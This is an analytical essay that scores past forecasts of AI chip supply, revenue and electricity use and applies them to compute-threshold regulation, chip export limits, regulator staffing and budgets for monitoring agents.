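### The compute forecast of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. Its supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), estimated how much computing power would exist, measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total peak calculating speed. Dean multiplied the total area of AI chips produced each year by their performance per unit of area. For 2025, an area equal to 9 million H100s, with 1.22 times the H100's performance per unit of area, gave 11 million H100-equivalents. Dean forecast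 that the world's stock would reach 18 million at the end of 2025, 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold roughly 20 million by the end of 2025 and that the stock had tripled during the year. The forecast was therefore close, but two errors lie behind it:

| H100-equivalents | Forecast | Epoch AI's estimate | Forecast ratio |
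|---|---|---|---|
| Stock at the end of 2024 | 8.5 million | about 6.7 million | 0.78 |
| Growth during 2025 | 2.1 times | 3 times | 1.4 |
| Stock at the end of 2025 | 18 million | about 20 million | 1.1 |

Dean probably started too high and certainly expected too little growth. The first error may be smaller than it looks, because Epoch AI's records begin between 2022 and 2024, depending on the manufacturer, and leave out smaller manufacturers. The outcome is also an estimate, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* bases on chip companies' revenue, prices and occasional disclosures. Most of its ranges extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, so a ratio of 1.1 is indistinguishable from a perfect forecast.

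The ratio also depends on whether chips are counted when they are sold or when they start running. If chips take three months to go from sale to operation, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, which gives a ratio of 0.89. If they take six months, about 12 million were running, which gives 0.67. Dean's figures come from production, so sales are the fairest comparison, but the forecast would have misled someone who wanted to know how much AI could run that winter.

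The forecast was about right on chip numbers but less accurate on electricity. Dean expected AI data centres to need 15 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or 0.83 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity, which Epoch AI converts into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 1.1 kilowatts each. If other companies' equipment is similar, the chips in operation needed between 13 and 18 gigawatts, and all those sold would need 22. Most of these figures are above the forecast.

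Dean also forecast that the leading AI company, modeled on OpenAI, would have an average of 1 million H100-equivalents of computing power during 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI at 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later, an average of about 0.9 million if it grew at a constant percentage rate. The spending forecast is harder to score because Dean's paper contains two. One table shows the company spending $12.5 billion on compute in 2025 and $30 billion in 2026, and another shows $16 billion and $40 billion. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion in 2025 and planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026. The 2025 forecast was 22% below the reported figure in the first table and matched it in the second.

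*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own forecasts, found AI progress running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, with growth in compute mostly on schedule. The possible exception was the largest single training run, as the graders' best guess was that nobody had trained a model with substantially more compute than OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. A forecast can therefore be accurate about the world's supply of chips but wrong about the largest model, which matters for laws that apply above a certain amount of training compute. The overall figure depends on the weighting, since 7 of the 15 numerical predictions concerned compute, and averaging all 15 gives 75%.

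In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) judged in November that AI's speedup of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario's schedule. Nine months earlier, the same group had found it behind schedule.

Other projections for the next dates fall on both sides of Dean's. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected the stock to grow two- to threefold that year, to between 40 and 60 million chips, while Dean forecast 40 million. A projection quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly* puts the stock at about 200 million by the end of 2028, doubling every nine months. That implies about 31 million at the end of 2026 and 79 million a year later, both about a fifth below Dean's forecasts. The projections may again differ in whether they count chips when companies buy them or when they switch them on.

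### Users, agents and revenue

OpenAI's annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue times twelve) reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, compared with $18 billion in the scenario. Respondents to a public forecasting survey for 2025 did worse, underestimating the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two.

In the scenario, the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of that year and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May. Dean had modelled the leader on OpenAI and assumed that corporate customers would pay for agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Customers did pay for agents, but they moved to Anthropic. A forecast for the whole industry is less affected by that kind of switch than a forecast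 for one firm.

Dean also underestimated how much computing power customers would use. He assumed that the leading company would devote 30% of its compute to outside users in 2025, but OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users. Serving users therefore took about 1.5 times as much compute as Dean had forecast, even though OpenAI's total was slightly lower than he had forecast.

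Companies' targets for particular products have often been too high. In December 2024 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI wanted 1 billion users within a year. ChatGPT had about 250 million weekly users then and 800 million in October 2025. Epoch AI estimated around 1 billion in September 2026, so OpenAI was at most nine months late. Inside Climate News' *Data Center Forecasts Keep Climbing and So Does Public Opposition* cites a report that OpenAI was also on track to fall about 90% short of its advertising revenue goal, a forecast ratio of 0.1.

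Salesforce, a business software company, announced in September 2024 that it aimed to have 1 billion AI agents at work by the end of 2025. By December 2025 it had reported about 18,500 deals for its agent product. The target would have required an average of about 54,000 agents per deal. Salesforce has never defined an agent precisely enough to determine whether it met the target, a problem similar to the one with Ericsson and Cisco's forecasts of 50 billion connected devices.

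These were goals meant to motivate staff and impress investors, so they were unsurprisingly too high. They also show that a fast-growing total can hide failing parts. OpenAI's advertising business could miss its goal by 90% while the company's computing budget tripled, because the money came from subscriptions and from programmers who used agents. A 2024 bottom-up forecast that listed advertising, chat and customer service might have missed the largest source of growth.

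### Electricity per prompt

In October 2023 Alex de Vries, a researcher in Amsterdam, published an estimate of AI's future electricity use in the journal *Joule* that newspapers around the world repeated. He started from the supply of chips. Nvidia was on course to ship 100,000 AI servers in 2023, and limited capacity for packaging the chips held it back. De Vries took 1.5 million servers a year as possible by 2027, when a new packaging plant was due to open. Each would draw between 6.5 and 10.2 kilowatts, the rated power of two Nvidia models with eight chips each. Running all year at full power, they would use

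1.5 million × 6.5 kW × 8,760 hours = 85.4 terawatt-hours

or 134 terawatt-hours with the larger model.

De Vries's figure for electricity use per server was too high, because servers seldom run at full power, but his number of chips was too low. Buyers in the United States alone bought 1.5 million AI servers in 2024, by Berkeley Lab's count, though these had fewer than five chips each on average. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that the world's stock of AI chips, then equivalent to 15 million H100s, could alone draw over 10 gigawatts. The rest of the servers and the buildings would roughly double that. At 60% of full load, 20 gigawatts would use 105 terawatt-hours a year, so AI probably reached the middle of de Vries's range by about 2026, at least a year early. The comparison favours him, since his figure covered only one year's output from one manufacturer.

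The article also cited an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that ChatGPT ran on 3,617 servers. These would use 564 megawatt-hours a day, or 2.9 watt-hours for each of 195 million daily requests. De Vries then considered an extreme case in which Google answered every search with similar AI. He calculated that this would use 29 terawatt-hours a year, but stressed that it was unlikely to happen soon.

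Google published its own measurement in August 2025. The median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours in May of that year, including idle machines and cooling, or 0.10 counting only the active AI chips. At 0.24 watt-hours, 9 billion searches a day would use 0.8 terawatt-hours a year, a thirty-sixth of the extreme case. People who kept using the estimate of 2.9 watt-hours as a constant were mistaken, but it may have been right when it was made. Google said that the energy for a median prompt had fallen 33-fold in twelve months, which implies about 8 watt-hours in May 2024.

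Use grew while the energy per prompt fell. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours, and the company was handling about 2.5 billion prompts a day that summer:

| | Early 2023 | Mid-2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests a day | 195 million | 2.5 billion | 12.8 times |
| Watt-hours per request | 2.9 | 0.34 | 0.12 times |
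| Megawatt-hours a day | 564 | 850 | 1.5 times |

A forecaster in 2023 who expected neither the number of prompts nor the electricity per prompt to change would have been within a factor of 1.5 of the total, by luck. OpenAI's data centre capacity was probably about 1.1 gigawatts in the middle of 2025, enough to use 26,000 megawatt-hours a day, and chat prompts would account for only 3% of that. The rest of the capacity was used for training, research, business customers, images, long reasoning and agents, or stood idle. Multiplying prompts by watt-hours per prompt can therefore give an accurate total for chat but is almost no help in estimating how much electricity an AI company needs.

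### Cheaper answers and longer tasks

The cost of a given result falls even faster than prices in the other cases. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. If people kept asking the same questions, spending on AI would shrink by more than 90% a year unless use rose 13-fold. Spending has risen instead, largely because people give AI longer tasks. Suppose that the work in an average task, measured in answers of last year's quality, also grows:

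| Growth in work per task in a year | Cost per task after a year | Growth in the number of tasks that keeps spending level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% of the old cost | 13 times |
| 4 times | 31% | 3.3 times |
| 13 times | 100% | none |
| 26 times | 200% | half as many tasks |

An agent that spends an hour writing a program can easily do hundreds of times the work of a chat reply, so the lower rows are realistic. OpenAI's compute spending tripled from 2025 to 2026. If every dollar bought 13 times as much, the company could get about 40 times as many results of the old quality. However, about half of its compute goes to research, and customers mostly want better results rather than more of them.

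A bottom-up forecast of AI spending now has to divide growth in the amount of work by the fall in cost per unit of work, and both factors are very large. If work grows 40-fold a year and costs fall 13-fold, spending grows 3.1-fold a year, or 29-fold in three years. If costs instead fall 8-fold a year, the three-year growth is 125-fold, and if they fall 20-fold, it is only 8-fold. Nobody knows the rate of decline well enough to choose between these forecasts. Epoch AI's own example, a science test, became about 750 times cheaper in under 18 months, whereas a 13-fold annual decline would have made it 47 times cheaper in 18 months.

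The two factors also depend on each other, since people hand over longer tasks when those tasks become affordable. Forecasting spending or chips directly is safer because both have grown much more steadily. Epoch AI found that the large cloud companies' capital spending had risen by about 70% a year and that the world's computing power had tripled.

### Supply as an anchor

Forecasts of chips have an advantage over forecasts of prompts while manufacturers can't deliver all the computing power that customers want. Measured use then depends on supply, so a forecaster can misjudge demand badly and still predict use correctly. Supply is also easier to predict than demand a year or two ahead, because factories and power connections take that long to build and companies announce them.

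Dean based the forecast on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips, and advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor. An AI accelerator needs both. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips, planned to expand its packaging capacity 1.6-fold a year through 2026. Dean guessed that TSMC would beat this plan and double its capacity each year, then divided by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to package, and did the same for memory. This gave growth of about 1.65-fold a year in chip area, and better designs would add a further 1.35-fold a year. Silicon production was not a constraint, because AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's most advanced production in 2023.

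The forecast for chips sold in 2025 was 11 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI counted about 13 million, 1.2 times the forecast. Spending in 2025 was 1.46 times what analysts had forecast early that year. The chip forecast was closer, as one would expect, but one pair of forecasts is weak evidence, and part of the difference between the two ratios comes from prices, which affect spending but not chip counts.

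Supply limits have also restrained the companies' own plans. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion in October because other firms were late in delivering capacity. Forecasters can learn a good deal about the next few years from Google's future purchase commitments, which totaled $924 billion at the end of September.

Manufacturing capacity is a reliable basis for forecasts only in the short term. De Vries also based his forecast on packaging capacity, but he looked four years ahead, and TSMC expanded far more in that time than he assumed. Dean expected growth in chip production to slow from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027, when AI would be using a large share of TSMC's most advanced factories. That forecast assumes that nobody will build many more factories, although a trillion dollars a year is a strong reason to build them.

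The input that limits growth can also change. In 2026, BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, published two forecasts of American data centre capacity in 2030. The one based on construction projects was 118 gigawatts, and the one based on expected chip deliveries was 42 gigawatts higher, according to Utility Dive. If both counts are right, some of the chips will lack buildings and power, and the lower number is the better forecast. But the project-based forecast has been too low before. BloombergNEF raised its 2030 figure by 52% in about six months, and actual capacity at the end of 2025 was 16% above its forecast.

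A single company's computing power can grow faster than the world's for a while if the company takes a larger share. Epoch AI gives the example of two leading companies that together hold 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple their own each year while the world total triples. They would hold 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five, and could then grow only as fast as the total. Chip supply is therefore a better guide to the world's computing power in 2027 than to Anthropic's.

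The anchor fails altogether if demand falls below supply, which can happen quickly when both are growing fast. For example, if demand is 1.5 times supply, and supply then triples in a year while demand doubles, the shortage ends. Use then depends on how much customers want and will pay for, which forecasters have been worst at estimating.

### One boom

Every outcome scored here dates from 2024 to 2026, when spending on AI rose almost without a pause, so none of these forecasters has yet had to predict a slump. Analysts underestimated spending three years running, but the misses probably share a cause and amount to little more than one test. The same applies to AMD's forecasts and to revenue forecasts. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found similar underestimates in forecasts of what AI systems would be able to do, with only the leaders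 of AI companies too optimistic, and only a little.

Correcting the 2027 forecast for past errors could be misleading. The consensus at the start of each year has been too low by a factor of about 1.4 on average, and applying that factor would raise the $1.1 trillion expected for 2027 to $1.5 trillion. Spending would have to double in a year to reach that, and the four companies would probably have to borrow much of the increase. Their free cash flow, the money left after investment, has fallen by 70% in a year to $62 billion, and it was negative at three of them in the latest quarter. British railway investors made the same kind of correction to the traffic takers' forecasts in 1845.

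## Using demand forecasts in compute governance and safety planning

Governments use computing power to decide which AI models to regulate and which countries may buy the best chips. Their rules last for years while the amounts of computing power they refer to multiply, so officials have to rely on forecasts. Under the European Union's AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic calculations that chips perform) to train it. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Under *Article 52*, developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that they will, and may argue that their model is an exception.

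California's 2025 law sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, including computing used for later fine-tuning, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Most of the law's requirements apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). The law therefore depends less on a forecast, because the number of companies with that much revenue will probably grow much more slowly than the number of large models.

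### How many models will cross the thresholds

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, started from the computing power used for all AI work and assumed that it would grow about 4.1-fold a year. This rate is a weighted average of the 3.4-fold growth in Dean's *Compute Forecast* and the 6.3-fold growth in training compute from 2017 to 2023. They gave Dean's figure three times the weight, a choice they describe as subjective. They then assigned 40% of the total in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028, to training models that companies release. They assumed that the largest model would take between 5% and 50% of each year's training compute, and spread the rest over smaller models in the same pattern as in past years.

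A month later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast the same quantity from the cost of the largest computing cluster, chip performance per dollar, the length of a training run, the number of models released each year, the number of models close in size to the largest, and the usual spread of model sizes.

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP, Kumar and Manning (90% range) | Above 10^26 FLOP, Kumar and Manning (90% range) | Above 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI |
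|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 30 |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 80 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | |

The two forecasts are close for 2026, but Epoch AI's is 1.7 times the other for 2027. Even if they agreed fully, that would be only weak evidence that they were right, because both teams used Epoch AI's database of notable models.

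Both teams tested their methods on past years. Kumar and Manning's 90% ranges contained every actual count from 2020 to 2023, which they call considerable evidence for the forecast. But they had set the model's parameters with data from 2017 to 2023, so they tested it on years they had already used to fit it. Epoch AI ran a stricter test, using only data up to 2022 to predict how many models would cross each of four compute thresholds in 2024. Its predictions missed by 5 models on average, and by 8.5 when it used only data up to 2019. For comparison, about 20 models crossed 10^25 FLOP in 2024. The test also extended the trend in training compute directly, whereas the real forecast builds it up from spending and chip prices, so those factors remain untested.

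There is little evidence so far on the accuracy of Kumar and Manning's forecast. Epoch AI has identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, the newest from about the middle of 2025, and the median forecast for that time was also about 33. This match is weak evidence of accuracy because roughly 30 of those models already existed when Kumar and Manning published in April. Epoch AI also lists 22 models that it believes are below the threshold but can't rule out, so the true number in mid-2025 was between 33 and 55.

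Counts of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP are even less certain. In Epoch AI's list, only xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, clearly exceeds that threshold. Claude Opus 4 probably used between 0.5 and 2 × 10^26. The estimate for GPT-4.5, 0.64 × 10^26, is based on benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Carnegie stated in October 2025 that only a few models exceeded 10^26, which is consistent with the low end of Kumar and Manning's range for that year.

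The number also depends on what counts as a model. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one because the company built R1 from V3. European guidelines treat a modified model as new if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, AI Accountability Lab plans to count OpenAI's Luna and Sol separately even if one is the base of the other. Ericsson's and Cisco's forecasts of connected devices similarly depended on what counted as a device.

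### Limits on chip exports

In January 2025 the US government introduced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presented as a way to simplify licensing for large and small chip orders. Under the framework, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security set allowances for individual countries in total processing performance, a measure of the chips' combined peak computing speed.

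A chip allowance that covers several years will be wrong if the forecast of need behind it is wrong. If officials expect a country to need 20,000 chips this year and 1.5 times as many in each following year, they would allow 95,000 over three years. If demand instead grows 2.5-fold a year, the country will need 195,000. That rate is realistic, since Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If officials forecast 2.5-fold growth and demand grew only 1.5-fold a year, they would allow 100,000 more chips than the country needed.

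Peak speed is also an imperfect unit for compute allowances. Epoch AI found that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. An allowance for the same peak speed would therefore cover about 1.8 times as much agent work a year later.

The government announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, though Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* reported in early 2026 that it had not formally done so. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials now review applications to sell chips similar to Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. One condition, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Eases Rules on Exports of Chips to China* (2026), is that total shipments to China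 and Macau not exceed 50% of shipments to customers in the United States.

Exporters can check a ratio like this against shipping records, and nobody has to estimate how many chips China needs. But if American purchases of these chips grow 2.5-fold, so does the permitted amount, and a planner trying to keep China's total below a certain level would again need a forecast.

Since November 2026, a US rule has also required exporters to get licences for chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). It also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. Shipping records don't show who rents a chip, so officials now have to estimate use as well as sales.

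### Staff and monitoring

The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for large models on 2 August 2026. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to a report from the week before (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Under Kumar and Manning's median forecasts, there would be about two models per staff member at the end of 2026 and almost five at the end of 2028.

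The hours each model requires are harder to forecast than the number of models. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after gaining its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter pointing out that the strictest duties depend on what developers themselves declare. Its signatories want the EU to be able to verify those claims, including how much computing power developers used. Checking a declaration takes far more work than filing it, so if the EU follows this advice, the hours per model could rise several times over without any new models.

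Training-compute thresholds do not reflect how widely people use a model. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that neither the European rule nor the revoked American executive order, which used a threshold of 10^26 operations, addressed inference. A model with 100 million users and a model with a thousand each count once, although supervising the more widely used one probably takes more work.

AI companies have to monitor internal use that is growing faster than any other quantity in this section. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. At that rate it would grow 64-fold in six months. That rate can't last long, because chip capacity is growing much more slowly, but a company that fixed its monitoring budget in January could easily find it inadequate by the summer.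 A company that instead reserves a fixed percentage of its agents' computing power for monitoring doesn't need a forecast, because the budget grows with use.

### From a forecast to years of lead time

Kumar and Manning's method lends itself to a worked example because it reduces to a short formula. In their data, models up to half the size of the largest one account for roughly half of a year's training compute, models up to a tenth of its size account for a tenth, and so on. The number of models released in a year with training compute above a threshold T is then about

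n = (1/s) × ln(s × C / T)

where C is the compute spent on training all released models that year and s is the largest model's share of it. In 2023, C was 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP and Google's Gemini Ultra used 37% of it. The formula gives 4.3 models above 10^25 FLOP, and there were 4. With Kumar and Manning's median assumptions, it reproduces their forecasts up to 2028 to within about two models.

C appears only inside the logarithm. With the largest model's share at its median of 16%, doubling the world's training compute adds only about four models a year, since most of the extra compute goes into making models larger. Halving that share, which happens when more companies train models of similar size, nearly doubles the number of models a year. In Epoch AI's analysis of its own forecast, the results also depended much more on how compute was spread over models, and on how many models there were,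 than on chip prices or the length of training runs.

The table gives each factor an error range and shows how an error of that size would change the forecast of 117 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2027:

| Factor | Evidence for the range | Typical error | Effect on the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used for AI | Five-year forecasts of mobile phones and data centre electricity missed by factors of 1.5 to 3.7 | 2 times | 1.12 times |
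| Share used to train released models | Serving users took 1.5 times as much of OpenAI's compute as Dean forecast | 1.5 times | 1.07 times |
| Largest model's share of training | Between 10% and 46% in recent years | 1.8 times | 1.45 times |
| What counts as a model | 33 models above the line, or 55 with the doubtful ones | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| All four, if independent | | | 1.75 times |

The combined figure comes from adding the squares of the logarithms. That figure implies about a two-thirds chance that the number at the end of 2027 will be between 67 and 205. Kumar and Manning's published range of 76 to 201 is slightly narrower, but they give it a 90% probability. They acknowledge that the range covers uncertainty about their model's parameters but not about which models the database includes.

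Suppose that each of the 36 people in the AI Office's unit can keep up with three models. This is an invented figure, since the Office has had its powers for only four months. The unit could then supervise 108 models:

| If the count turns out to be | It passes 108 in | Hiring should start by |
|---|---|---|
| 1.75 times the forecast | mid-2026 | early 2025 |
| As forecast | October 2027 | April 2026 |
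| The forecast divided by 1.75 | mid-2029 | late 2027 |

The last column assumes that hiring and training take 18 months, and the bottom row assumes that about 55 more models cross the threshold in 2029. The three-year range is too wide to predict when the unit will run out of capacity, but narrow enough to decide what to do. Hiring should already have begun in two of the three cases. In the third, starting now would leave the new staff without enough work for about a year.

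The true range is probably wider, because the errors are unlikely to be independent. If many new companies start training large models, the largest model's share falls and the number of modified versions rises, and both changes raise the count.

### What errors cost

The consequences of an error depend on the decision:

| Decision | Forecast too high | Forecast too low |
|---|---|---|
| Staff to supervise models | Some staff have too little to do | Risky models go unexamined |
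| Threshold for regulation | Officials raise it and exempt models they could have supervised | A small office spreads its work over too many models |
| Chip allowance for a country | Owners rent or resell the surplus | Companies lose sales and buyers look for other suppliers |
| Computing power for monitoring | The company uses the surplus for something else | Agents run without monitoring |
| Power for data centres | Other customers pay for idle plants | Data centres wait, or the grid runs short |

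Planners should base staffing and monitoring capacity on a figure near the top of their forecast range, not the median. A surplus costs little and is easy to use elsewhere, while a shortage could let a dangerous model or agent go unnoticed.

By contrast, if chip export controls are meant to limit a rival's computing power, it makes sense to start with a low estimate of need and raise it later. The government can refuse a licence today and grant it next quarter, but it can't recall chips that have left the country, and they may work for five years or more. The argument is weaker for friendly countries, where surplus chips do less harm and a refusal may push customers towards other suppliers for good.

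Raising a threshold is easy to reverse in law. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that Erben and colleagues recommend moving the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP. By Kumar and Manning's medians, this would have exempted 53 of the 77 models above the current threshold at the end of 2026. The change would save a lot of staff time, but officials would also stop receiving notifications that they could use to judge whether it was a mistake.

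Electricity is the one case where overestimating and underestimating demand are both very expensive. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* reports that the Washington reactor bonds lost nearly 90% of their value, and that in August 2020 a heat wave raised Californian demand above the planners' targets and grid operators cut off nearly half a million people. New gas plants take about four years and transmission lines more than ten, so a utility can't simply wait for better information.

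### The comparison with radio spectrum

The American mobile data forecast for 2014 was wrong mainly because of the formula that converted traffic into spectrum. AI regulators rely on a similar conversion when they treat training compute as a measure of risk. Epoch AI cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. At those rates, a developer could match a 10^25 FLOP model two years later with between 0.04 × 10^25 and 0.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Even a perfect forecast of how many models exceed a 10^25 FLOP threshold would not count the equally capable models trained with less compute.

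Underestimating efficiency led spectrum regulators to set aside more spectrum than operators needed, but it would lead AI regulators to cover too few models.

Spectrum and compute differ in other ways too. Spectrum is fixed, but manufacturers make more chips every quarter, and a government can change a threshold much faster than it can clear a band. Spectrum regulators also wanted to meet demand, so they could act directly on a good forecast of it. Officials who restrict exports want some buyers to have less than they would like, and they can't determine how much less from a forecast of need.

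### Practices that the record supports

Forecasters should publish their factors and ranges, as Kumar and Manning and Epoch AI did, so that others can recalculate the forecasts with wider errors. They should also check whether their combined forecasts add up to a plausible total, which the traffic takers of the 1840s never did. When Epoch AI's researchers added up the power that all their projected training runs would need in 2030, the total was unreasonably high, so they cut the cost of the largest cluster in their main scenario from $300 billion to $200 billion.

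Checking earlier editions of a forecast against actual outcomes is just as important and less common. A yearly table of earlier forecasts beside the latest count would take little work to produce. For forecasts of model counts, the forecaster shouldn't be the only source of the actual count. Epoch AI currently supplies one forecast, the data behind the other, and the list readers would use to check both. The notifications that developers send to the European Commission could provide an independent count if the Commission published the totals.

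Where possible, legislators should base rules on quantities that someone measures, and set a date for reviewing the rules. California's technology department must reassess the definitions in the state's law every year, because the drafters expected more models to cross its threshold. The European Commission can update its threshold but has no formula or fixed schedule for doing so. Kumar and Manning also examined a moving threshold that covers every model with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest one so far. Their median forecast is that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, which would make staffing much easier to plan.

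A moving threshold has two weaknesses. If the compute of the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, as in Epoch AI's main scenario, a new model as large as today's largest would fall outside the rule after about 18 months, even though it would be no safer. Regulators also have to know the size of the largest run, and estimates of it differ. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 used seven times as much compute as GPT-4.5, while the AI Futures Project's graders guessed that nobody had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5.

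Planners should also prefer steps they can reverse, and make applicants bear some of the cost of being wrong. AEP Ohio, a utility with significant growth in demand, imposed extra requirements on data centres that wanted a connection in 2025, and its queue fell from 30 gigawatts to 13. The Bulletin's article recommends deposits and "take-or-pay" contracts, under which a data centre pays for power it reserved but didn't use. It also suggests planning for many scenarios at once. If seven out of nine scenarios require a new power plant, the plant is probably a safe choice, and the utility can prepare separately for the other two.

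Forecasters should be independent of those who profit from the answer. The case for this is limited, because companies with something to sell have often forecast too little and independent analysts have also made large errors. But independence at least removes the suspicion that a forecast was shaped by profit. It would be useful in chip exports, where President Trump agreed to allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers in exchange for 25% of the revenue. The government therefore earns more if it decides that it can safely export more chips.

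### Objections

Forecast errors for railways and telephones are still relevant to AI, although some people will object that a handful of companies make AI chips and outsiders can follow them from factory to user. Epoch AI now estimates who sells the chips, who owns them and how much computing power five leading developers use. Such data do improve forecasts of total computing power, as Dean's showed. But in the worked example, an error of a factor of two in that total changes the number of regulated models by only 12%. The large errors come from the number of competing companies and the definition of a model, which can't be learned from chip sales. The 2007 forecast of data centre electricity was also based on good data on equipment sales, and it was still almost 50% too high after four years.

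Waiting for measurements may also be too slow, since a model could do harm before anyone counts it, but some measurements come early. Developers in Europe must notify the Commission as soon as they know that a model will cross the threshold, which may be months before they finish it. Chip deliveries also give some warning, since Epoch AI found that models trained on a new Nvidia chip were usually published about ten months after the chip arrived. Ten months is enough time to revise a threshold or shift computing power to monitoring, but not to build a power line, or to hire and train evaluators if that takes 18 months. For those slower decisions, a forecast with a wide range is the best that planners can get.

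The hardest problem is that forecasts and the rules based on them change what people build. A developer who wants to avoid the European rules can stop training at 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Kumar and Manning warn that regulation may discourage companies from releasing models above the threshold, and Epoch AI's forecast leaves this effect out. If the number of models is then lower than forecast, nobody can tell whether the forecast was wrong or the rule discouraged releases. Forecasters can reduce the problem by publishing one forecast with the rule and another without it, and by scoring their forecasts of inputs that the rule barely affects, such as chip sales. Regulators can look for an unusual number of models just under the threshold, if developers report the training compute of those models too.
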